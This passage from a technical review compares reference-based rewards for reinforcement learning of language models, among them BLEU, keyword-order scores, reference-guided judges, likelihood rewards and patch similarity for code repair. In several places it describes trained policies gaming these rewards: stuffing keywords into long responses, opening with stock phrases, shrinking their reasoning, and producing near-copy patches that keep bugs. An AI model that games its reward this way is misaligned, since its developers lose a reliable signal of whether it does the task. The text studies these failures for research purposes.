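| Higher score from an 8B reward model | 76.7% |
| Higher score from a 27B reward model | 77.6% |

The figure for the 27B model is 75.6% in the paper's introduction but 77.6% in the section that reports the experiment. BLEU therefore closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between the length rule and the better reward model. On a larger sample sorted by subject, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

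Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with reference responses from the Tülu 3 data. They had the starting model answer each prompt and kept the 5,000 on which its BLEU score was lowest. They ran GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt, with BLEU as the only reward. Other runs replaced BLEU with the 8B reward model or a random reward, or used SFT on the same references. GPT-4.1-mini graded the resulting models on four general instruction-following benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

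| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | no meaningful gain | below 30.1 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward is an important control because other researchers had found that Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Here it did not meaningfully improve the 7B model and made the 3B model worse, while BLEU added 10.3 points to the 7B model, so the gain depends on the comparison with the reference. BLEU nearly matched the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and scored 2.4 points below it on the 3B model. On Llama, one pass of SFT beat both BLEU and the reward model. With as many update steps as GRPO, SFT also beat BLEU on both Qwen models,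 which weakens the case that BLEU improves on plain imitation.

The choice of training prompts mattered a good deal. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 when trained on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones, 38.8 on medium ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which was below its starting score. A likely reason is that the starting model often ignores the instruction. For example, it produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it when asked for headlines about bio-energy. Even a crude count of words shared with the reference can distinguish a real attempt from a response like this, but it may be of little use for ranking several decent responses.

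Chang and colleagues also looked for signs that the policy had learned to collect n-grams instead of answering well. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not set up the test, compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model-trained one in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. On an automatic fact-checker, the BLEU-trained model scored higher on two of three sets of questions and about the same on the third. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the reward-model-trained one 67.2. The BLEU-trained 7B model opened 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain it. Training with the reward model produced a similar habit with "Sure!", so GRPO may be amplifying a tendency that Qwen already had.

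### Key points in order, and checks on style

When a reference gives a departure time, BLEU gives the phrase "to Leeds leaves" as much weight as the time itself. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to score only the words that matter. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points a response must cover and, for each point, picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text.

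During training, a program finds these keywords in the rollout and notes their order. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the rollout, repeats included. The content reward is

$$r_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m),\,\text{len}(K_y^m)\big)},$$

where $M$ is the number of key points and LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of items that both sequences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

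Suppose the keywords for the Leeds example are "last train", "Leeds" and "nine". A rollout that mentions all three in that order scores 1, and one that mentions Leeds first scores 2/3. A rollout that lists the keywords four times scores 3/12, because the extra mentions increase the denominator. The method still misses synonyms, so "The final service to Leeds leaves at 9 tonight" matches one keyword and scores 1/3, while the response with the wrong time matches two and scores 2/3. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point.

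The style reward comes from short Python functions, which the language model also writes in advance. They check measurable traits of the reference, such as length and Markdown formatting, and each has a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards. The method, called RLVRR, needs no reward model in memory and adds 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for a reward model.

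Removing or replacing one part at a time shows what each contributes. These are averages over five benchmarks of open-ended instructions for Qwen2.5-3B, which starts at 9.6:

| Version of the reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords taken directly, without key points | 30.2 |
| No weights on the style checks | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
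| Keywords chosen by word statistics (TF-IDF) | 27.4 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, in any order | 17.8 |

In the last row, the content reward measured only how many keywords appeared. The policy wrote very long responses to include more of them, and did slightly worse than with no content reward. Training with randomly chosen keywords and the ordered formula scored 27.0, so preventing keyword stuffing mattered far more than choosing good keywords.

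Jiang and colleagues also compared RLVRR with other ways to use the same references. All runs used 10,000 prompts except the last.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| SFT on 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |

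BLEU does noticeably worse here than in Chang and colleagues' experiments, trailing both SFT and the reward model. Prompt selection may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues sampled their prompts at random, and in the 1,000-prompt experiment above, BLEU scored 4.6 points lower with random prompts than with the hardest ones. RLVRR clearly beats SFT when both use the same prompts, but its lead shrinks to about a point when SFT gets ten times as many.

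### Showing the reference to a judge

A language model that reads both a response and a reference can recognise that "final service" and "last train" mean the same thing. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied judges that use a reference to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. They prompted the judges to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches its quality, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

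The study tested eleven open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with references from GPT-4o. Without a reference, the judges agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time using a basic prompt and 73.7% using the study's own prompt. With a reference and instructions for using it, agreement rose to 79.1%. An older prompt that supplied a reference with little guidance reached only 74.8%. Asking only which response was more similar to the reference gave 77.7%, so similarity accounts for most of the benefit. Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

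Because these judges compare pairs, Shi and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on references that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for 60,000 instructions. The fine-tuned model then wrote five responses per instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, using the reference. The responses it rated highest and lowest became the DPO pair. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4's responses on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, as graded by a GPT-4-class model.

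| Training | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| then DPO, self-judging without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
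| then DPO, self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| then DPO with a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

ROUGE is another n-gram measure, while BERTScore compares words by their vector representations and so gives some credit for synonyms. Both trailed the judge with a reference by 14 to 19 points on AlpacaEval. Giving the judge a reference added about 5 points, except on Arena-Hard for Qwen, where the 2.3-point difference is within the margin of error. The reference clearly helped both models on coding and mathematics questions but helped Qwen less on creative tasks, which fits the idea that a reference helps most when it contains facts a weak judge would otherwise get wrong.

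These scores have a bias that is hard to remove. DeepSeek-V3 itself wins 84.8% of comparisons under AlpacaEval's grader, so a policy that learns to resemble its responses will do well on that benchmark whether the resemblance is in substance or in style.

### Better references, and more of them

A stronger model doesn't necessarily write a more useful reference. When Chang and colleagues used a single reference, BLEU matched users' preferences more than 72% of the time if Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote the reference. With references from a 0.5B Qwen model, the rate was 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer response. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's, it was only 69.5%. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses being scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. In a long reference, the unmatched n-grams far outnumber the few that distinguish one response from another.

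Length probably mattered in training too. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts, ended with very different scores depending on who had written the references:

| Source of references | Average length in tokens | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (people and models) | not given | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | – | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
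| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

With Gemini's references, the policy barely improved on its starting score of 34.3. The policy could write at most 512 tokens, so many rollouts would have incurred the brevity penalty regardless of quality. References from Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, worked about as well as DeepSeek-V3's. Across the five models that supplied references, agreement with users correlated only weakly with the training result (0.34), too weakly to be a basis for choosing a reference source.

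Using more references helps a little. Combining references from five sources worked better than using any of the model-written sources alone, but not better than using the Tülu 3 responses, nearly half of which are human-written. Going from one reference to three raised RLVRR's score by 0.4 points. Using Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4o-mini to write both the references and the checks lowered RLVRR's score from 31.1 to 28.9, although SFT's score fell by a similar amount.

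In Shi and colleagues' experiments, reference quality mattered mainly in the SFT stage. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, Llama's AlpacaEval score after SFT fell from 53.9 to 28.7. The final model's score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, so training with the judge did not recover the loss. But on Arena-Hard, the final scores were almost the same, at 58.3 and 58.7.

### How probable the reference is

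For a likelihood reward, the policy writes its reasoning $z$, and the program then puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would go. One pass through the model gives the probability of that reference, $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$. The reward is based on this probability because good reasoning should make the right answer more probable.

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses this probability directly as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, the expected exact-match reward after reasoning $z$ is

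$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

VeriFree has the same objective as exact match but less noise. If some reasoning leads to the reference answer 30% of the time, exact match returns 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, whereas VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. When several strings are correct, VeriFree's reward can fall below the average reward from a perfect verifier. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and the policy, after sound reasoning, would write 8/5 with probability 0.5 and 1.6 with probability 0.4. A perfect verifier would accept 90% of its answers, but VeriFree's reward is 0.5. In a test on mathematics, adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly.

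Long references create a more serious problem, because their probability is a product with one factor per token. Compare two pieces of reasoning, one of which gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.80 and the other, slightly better, 0.82:

| Length of reference | Probability at 0.80 | Probability at 0.82 | Log-probability at 0.80 | Log-probability at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.51 | 0.55 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
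| 300 tokens | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ | −66.9 | −59.5 |

At 300 tokens both probabilities are effectively zero, and so is the difference between them. The difference in log-probability, however, grows from 0.07 to 7.4, because log-probability is a sum over tokens. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which could in principle rescale even a tiny difference, but programs usually add a small constant to the divisor, which would keep the result near zero. VeriFree uses RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

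Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, also used RLOO to compare these rewards. They tested short answers to mathematics problems and long answers, which were mathematical proofs and responses to general instructions. They measured success on the long answers by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is lower when the policy assigns the reference a higher probability. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B.

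| Training | MATH, most probable tokens | MATH, sampled | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.2% | 16.6% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | 55.4% | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability per token | 57.4% | 47.3% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 2.77 | 5 |

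For short answers, all the likelihood rewards do as well as exact match or slightly better, provided the model always outputs its most probable token. With random sampling, log-probability falls 11 points behind. A drop in the reference's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the probability reward by 0.009 but the log-probability reward by 2.3. Log-probability therefore trains the policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

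On proofs, the policy learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. Log-probability reached the same perplexity as SFT, but only because the reasoning shrank to five formatting tokens, so the method had turned into SFT. Average probability, the reward *RLPR* uses, gave nearly the same result. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning initially went with a lower log-probability for the reference, which would push the policy towards shorter reasoning. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the results worse. The researchers note that in an earlier study, a related reward eventually beat SFT on long answers, after roughly ten times as much training.

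Perplexity on a reference also doesn't show whether the policy's own responses are any good. Jiang and colleagues did grade such responses. With the average-probability reward, the 3B model scored 27.5 and the 7B model scored 36.7, both less than a point above SFT.

VeriFree's experiments mostly use the short, checkable answers that suit the method. The training set has 61,000 questions from many subjects, with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Qwen3-8B rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.9% when trained with a model-based verifier. On the harder SuperGPQA, it reached 38.0%, compared with 37.1% for the verifier run. The two methods were level at 1.7 billion parameters. Training a 4B model on a dataset with some longer answers changed its MMLU-Pro score only from 63.5% to 63.2%, but that dataset still consists of questions with checkable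 answers, not essays or proofs.

### Tests on the trained task and on others

Most of these results are for the kind of task the policy trained on, though usually with questions from a new source.

| Reward | Outputs it suits | Tests of the trained kind | Tests of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | General instructions that the starting model often fails to follow | New sets of instructions | Knowledge, science, mathematics, code |
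| Key points and style | Responses that must cover known points in a known format | New sets of instructions | Knowledge, science, mathematics, code |
| Judge with reference | Text that a judge can compare, especially with facts to check | New sets of instructions | None |
| Probability | Answers of a few tokens with one usual wording | New exam questions, now multiple-choice | Mathematics, after training without it |
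| Log-probability | Short answers; on long ones it becomes SFT | New questions from the training datasets | None |

Qwen3-8B still improved on a set of mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning with VeriFree on data with all mathematics removed. The experiment had no random-reward run, so it can't separate better reasoning from effects that any training might have had.

Jiang and colleagues did include a random reward, and it changes how their transfer results look. These are scores for Qwen2.5-3B after training on open-ended instructions only:

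| Training | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC (science) | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.8 | 75.6 | 54.0 | 66.5 |
| Random reward | 66.9 | 73.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| BLEU reward | 67.2 | 82.0 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| SFT | 66.1 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| RLVRR | 67.9 | 85.7 | 60.6 | 66.0 |

RLVRR gained 6.6 points on MATH, but the random reward gained 5.7, so the reference contributed little there. The 10-point gain on ARC depended on the reference, although SFT also achieved most of it. Code scores did not improve. When training started from Qwen's official instruction-tuned models, RLVRR raised the average of these four tests by only 0.6 points at 3B and 0.2 at 7B. Much of the transfer seen when training started from the untuned model may therefore come from learning to answer questions in the expected form.

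Mixing the two kinds of training data worked better than relying on transfer. On a wider set of six mathematics benchmarks, the untuned 3B model scored 46.1. RLVRR on instructions alone raised this to 49.8, and exact-match training on mathematics alone raised it to 51.9. But the model trained only on mathematics scored just 22.6 on open-ended instructions. A model trained on the same total number of prompts, half mathematics scored by exact match and half instructions scored by RLVRR, reached 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on instructions.

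## Scoring code by its similarity to a reference program

Two correct programs may have little wording in common, but trainers can run a program and test what it does without a reference text. They score code by its similarity to a reference program mainly when they can't run it or when running it takes too many resources.

### When running the tests is impractical

Trainers usually use this method for software repair. Someone files an issue, or fault report, for a project, and a developer submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. Once the project's maintainers merge the patch, trainers can put the issue in a prompt and use the patch as the reference. The code-hosting site GitHub has a vast number of such pairs.

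Running the project's tests is much harder. Trainers must rebuild the software as it was on that day, with the right version of every library, usually inside an isolated environment called a Docker container. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that managing so many containers had limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 distinct problems. Tests also take time to run. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that a reward based on tests roughly doubled the training time of two models, compared with a reward based on simple checks of format and syntax.

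In code completion, the model continues a half-written program, and the result is often a fragment that can't run. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reference-based rewards for this task.

The danger is that similar code may behave differently. Suppose an alarm should sound when a total reaches a limit. The original program checks `total == limit`, so it stays silent if the total jumps past the limit. Here are the line from the merged patch and two rollouts:

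```python
if total >= limit:
if total > limit:
if limit <= total:
```

The second line keeps part of the bug, because the alarm stays silent when the total equals the limit. The third line is correct.

SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, is a common way to compare them. It finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then looks for further shared runs on either side. The score is twice the number of matched characters divided by the combined length of the strings. All 17 characters of the faulty line match characters in the 18-character reference, so it scores 34/35, or 0.97. The correct line has 18 characters, but only 9 match in the same order, so it scores 18/36, or 0.50.

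### SWE-RL

Later systems copied or modified the design of Meta's SWE-RL, released in February 2025. The policy receives an issue with the relevant code, reasons about the fault and writes its edits, which a program converts into a standard patch. The reward is −1 if the edits break the required format. Otherwise it is the similarity between the policy's patch and the merged one, which SequenceMatcher scores from 0 to 1.

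The trained model did improve on real tests, although the worked example suggests that scoring code by similarity could go badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 GitHub issues, each with tests that check whether a fix works. On the repair step, the SWE-RL model fixed 174 of them (34.8%), and a version trained with SFT fixed 148 (29.6%).

Text similarity is a reasonable guide to whether a policy has found the right place in the code, which it must do before it can choose between `>` and `>=`. Meta's researchers also tried a reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the merged patch, but it worked less well than the continuous score. Developers can write most fixes in many ways, so exact matches are rare, and GRPO learns nothing from a group without one.

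The researchers also reported that the gains carried over to tasks outside software repair, including mathematics and the use of code libraries, but their evidence is weaker than this claim implies. On the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 63.2 to 73.7 when answers had to appear in the required format. With lenient marking, which also accepts correct answers in other forms, it rose only from 70.9 to 73.7. So 7.7 of the 10.5 points came from answers that the starting model already got right but put in the wrong format. The other 2.8 points may reflect better mathematics, but showing that comparing patches caused them would require a control run with a format-only reward, like Hou's. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests the use of libraries, the score did not change.

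### Partial credit for updating old code

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested exact and graded comparisons on a narrower task. Software libraries often rename functions or change what they do, but language models keep using the versions they saw in training. Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 examples in which the policy receives old code and a note about a change, and has to update the code. GPT-4 wrote the old and new code, and human experts reviewed it.

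The main reward uses edit similarity ($ES$), which depends on how many edits would turn the policy's code into the reference. Code with invalid syntax gets −2. Any other code gets

$$3.5 \times ES - 1.5,$$

which ranges from −1.5 to 2. A separate reward of +1 or −1 covers the format of the response.

NumPy, a numerical library, replaced `np.product(x)` with `np.prod(x)`. If the policy leaves the old line unchanged, its output is three deletions away from the reference. The old line is the longer of the two, at 13 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/13, or 0.77, and the reward is 1.19. That is a high reward for an unchanged line, but a rollout that makes the change gets 2, and GRPO reinforces the better rollout. The ranking is usually right here because the old code and the note leave few other ways to write the answer.

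The researchers tested the trained models on CodeUpdateArena, where the model reads a note about a changed function and writes a new program that uses it. Language models generated these changes, so the trained models couldn't have seen them in training. The benchmark scores programs by running its own tests, so resembling a reference program doesn't raise the score. The table shows how each reward changed the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved on the first try, which started at 67.3%.

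| Reward, in addition to format | Without syntax check | With syntax check |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.3 | – |
| Exact match | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| Edit similarity | +5.4 | +7.4 |

Graded scores beat exact match by more than six points in both columns. Before training, fewer groups had identical rewards under the graded score, which is consistent with the gain coming from groups in which no rollout is an exact match. Replacing GRPO with DAPO raised the final score from 74.6% to 78.7%.

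The improvement did not extend to general programming. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, the same model solved 138 before training, 135 after GRPO and 134 after DAPO. A DeepSeek model trained in the same way gained 4.5 points on CodeUpdateArena but solved six fewer HumanEval+ problems after GRPO and four fewer after DAPO. SFT on the same data reduced both models' performance more.

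### Asking a model whether two patches agree

Wang and colleagues kept the merged patch as the reference but replaced character matching with a model's judgement. They show both patches to Kimi-Dev-72B, a model built for software repair, and ask a yes-or-no question about whether they are equivalent in meaning. The reward is the probability that the model gives to "yes", much like the soft reward in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. In full, for a generated patch $\hat p$ and a merged patch $p^*$,

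$$r(\hat p,p^*)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the two patches match exactly}\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat p \text{ leaves the code unchanged}\\ -1 & \text{if } \hat p \text{ cannot be parsed}\\ P(\text{yes}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line closes an obvious loophole, since code that no one has touched can look very like code with a small fix.

To compare the two measures, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each. They also tried setting any similarity score below 0.5 to 0. The table shows the average share of SWE-bench issues fixed over four attempts per issue. In one test, the prompt contained the files that needed changing. In the other, it contained the four files that a search step ranked highest, which might not include the right ones.

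| Reward | Correct files given | Four files from search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, with cut-off | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Model-judged similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Model-judged similarity, with cut-off | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while the model's low scores are still informative. This is plausible because even unrelated patches share keywords, brackets and indentation, and small differences in this overlap are weak evidence of which patch is closer to working.

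However, the measured effect is tiny. If the test used all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, adding the cut-off to text similarity solved one more issue when the prompt contained the correct files and two more when the files came from search. The best model-judged run beat the best text-based run by one issue in the first test and three or four in the second. Chance alone can move an average over four attempts per issue by that much. Each reward was also tested on only one trained model, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The evidence for a gain over the starting model is stronger. With files from search, that gain ranges from 12 issues for plain text similarity to about 17 for the model's judgement.

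The last of several reinforcement-learning stages for the final Nemotron-Cascade models used the model-judged reward without the cut-off. In this stage, the 14B model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.6% to 43.1%. Its scores on ten other benchmarks, covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and competitive programming, changed by at most 0.7 points, and the two competitive-programming scores fell slightly. Unlike the SWE-RL model, it had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction following, so it had less to gain from learning to format its answers properly. The lack of any gain in mathematics fits the view that much of SWE-RL's mathematics gain came from better formatting.

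*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) repeats the approach with a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, because most of its repair examples still had no container. It ignores any prompt on which no rollout scores above 0.5, after finding that such prompts made training less stable and less effective. Without this filter, GRPO would reinforce the best of several poor patches.

The policy in that study trained on single-step repair, in which it reads a few files and writes a patch. The researchers also tested it in OpenHands, a framework that lets the model work as an agent, searching the project, editing files and running tests. Its average there rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, a gain of about five issues in 500, compared with twelve in the single-step setting. After this stage, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* switched to rewards from real tests to train the agent.

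### Similarity as a second opinion on failed tests

When containers are available, trainers can run the tests first and use similarity only for patches that fail. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), was trained this way. A patch that passes all the hidden tests gets a reward of 1. A failing patch gets 0 if its similarity to the merged patch is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise.

In the alarm example, `limit <= total` now gets 1, however little it resembles the reference, and `total > limit` gets 0. Similarity can no longer rank a broken near-copy above a working fix. Similarity matters most on problems the policy never solves, where tests alone would give every rollout the same reward. At the start, the policy never solved 5,700 of the 12,600 training problems for *CWM*.

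On such problems, the similarity reward can again reinforce code that does not work. If all eight rollouts in a group fail and four of them clear the 0.5 similarity threshold, plain GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1, as much as a correct patch would earn in a group where half the rollouts pass. The policy may learn to edit the right lines, as intended, but it may also learn to imitate fixes without making them work. The researchers say that early ablations favoured the similarity term, but they do not give the size of the benefit. On these hard problems, they also added the hidden test to the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from 0% to about 30%. They removed the hints later in training.

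*Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses test results instead of similarity as the reward, on the grounds that this reduces shortcuts and improves solutions. Its model fixed 302 issues in SWE-bench Verified (60.4%), compared with 174 for SWE-RL. The two systems differ in their starting models, other training and test procedures, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward.

Like similarity to a reference program, tests can be an imperfect measure of code. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that many of the tests used for training are unreliable because language models wrote them. Tests also give the same reward to a careful fix and a clumsy one if both pass, or to a near miss and a hopeless attempt if both fail. The study found that adding a score that did not depend on running the code improved training.

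### Five rewards on four models

The systems above change many things at once. Ouyang and colleagues tried to isolate the reward by training four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 1,438 problems with GRPO. The problems come from the hard part of AceCode, a set of programming exercises with tests and reference solutions. The researchers compared five rewards:

- Format: 1 if a program can extract code from the response.
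- Syntax: 1 if Python can parse the code.
- Static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running anything.
- Similarity: a weighted comparison with the reference solution.
- Execution: the share of tests that the code passes.

The similarity reward gives a weight of 0.3 to a comparison of tokens and short token sequences, and 0.7 to a comparison of syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of the code. The tree comparison counts each type of element, such as an `if` statement or a "greater than" operator, and each link between an element and its parent.

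In the alarm example, the faulty line and the correct line each differ from the reference by one operator, so their tree scores are equal, with no penalty for swapping the two sides of the comparison. But the token part of the score is still higher for the faulty line, which keeps more of the tokens in their original order, so the faulty line again scores higher overall, by a smaller margin.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, generate text from left to right, like most language models. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The researchers tested the trained models on the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short exercises, and LiveCodeBench, which has harder and more recent problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to catch faults that the originals miss.

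The published scores are proportions, and converting them to numbers of problems shows how much each result depends on a few answers. The table gives the change from the starting model after training with similarity or tests as the only reward.

| Model | HumanEval (164), similarity | HumanEval, tests | MBPP+ (378), similarity | MBPP+, tests | LiveCodeBench (1,055), similarity | LiveCodeBench, tests |
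|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −3 | +5 | 0 | +4 | −18 | −6 |
| Seed-Coder | −1 | 0 | +7 | −1 | +2 or 3 | +2 or 3 |
| DiffuCoder | +6 | −10 | −5 | +14 | −66 | −11 |
| Dream-Coder | −10 | −3 | +5 | +5 | +14 | +26 |

Rewarding similarity sharply cut DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score, from 0.134 to 0.071, or from 141 problems to 75. The same reward gave Seed-Coder its best MBPP+ score, but the rise from 0.712 to 0.730 is only seven problems. The researchers used one random seed, 42, for every configuration and report no repeat runs. Always choosing the most probable output at test time removes one source of chance, but a different seed could still change the course of training, so most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

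The similarity reward raised five of the twelve scores and lowered six. The test-based reward raised six and lowered five, so even the more faithful reward did not reliably improve scores on these problems.

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking as an alternative to tests because it needs neither a reference program nor a container. With static checking as the only reward, DiffuCoder solved four more problems on HumanEval and over 20 more on LiveCodeBench, and Dream-Coder solved six more on HumanEval. However, Qwen2.5-Coder solved five fewer on HumanEval and four fewer on MBPP+. The checker, Pylint, doesn't test whether a program does what it is meant to do, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can score well.

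The study also varied the difficulty of the training problems for Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder. These are the numbers solved after training with similarity alone:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 145 | 313 | 107 | 141 |
| Easy | 149 | 313 | 98 | 133 |
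| Hard | 142 | 295 | 113 | 75 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, similarity worked better on easy problems. The researchers suggest that a program resembling the reference is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard. This fits the alarm example, since a hard problem has more places to make a small mistake. DiffuCoder's HumanEval score rose while its LiveCodeBench score fell sharply. The researchers suggest that it got better at problems like those it trained on and worse at unfamiliar ones, but this is still a guess because they ran each setting only once.

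### Combining and staging the rewards

Ouyang and colleagues then combined the rewards, starting with format and execution and adding syntax, static checking and similarity in turn. They ran these combinations on Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder. The last step isolates the effect of adding similarity to the other four.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench |
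|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 145 | 313 | 107 | 141 |
| Execution alone | 150 | 307 | 97 | 130 |
| Four rewards, without similarity | 143 | 325 | 94 | 69 |
| All five | 149 | 313 | 96 | 101 |

With the similarity reward added, Qwen2.5-Coder solved six more problems on HumanEval and twelve fewer on LiveCodeBench. DiffuCoder solved 32 more LiveCodeBench problems with the addition, but still 40 fewer than before any training. Training on similarity alone had lowered DiffuCoder's total by 66, so a reward's effect when used alone evidently does not reliably predict its effect when added to other rewards.

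DiffuCoder did better when the rewards came in stages. Training first rewarded format, then syntax, static checking and finally execution, moving to the next reward whenever the recent average of the current one passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder solved 106 problems on HumanEval and 146 on LiveCodeBench, close to its starting scores on both. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 148 and 320. The schedules didn't include similarity, so they don't show whether it would work as an early stage before tests.

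Ouyang and colleagues attribute DiffuCoder's sensitivity to its architecture. A diffusion model fills a fixed number of blanks, so it can't respond to a reward by writing more. But the training settings also differed. The diffusion models could write at most 256 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other models, and their rewards were not rescaled within each group. Either difference could account for part of the result.

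### When similarity can replace tests

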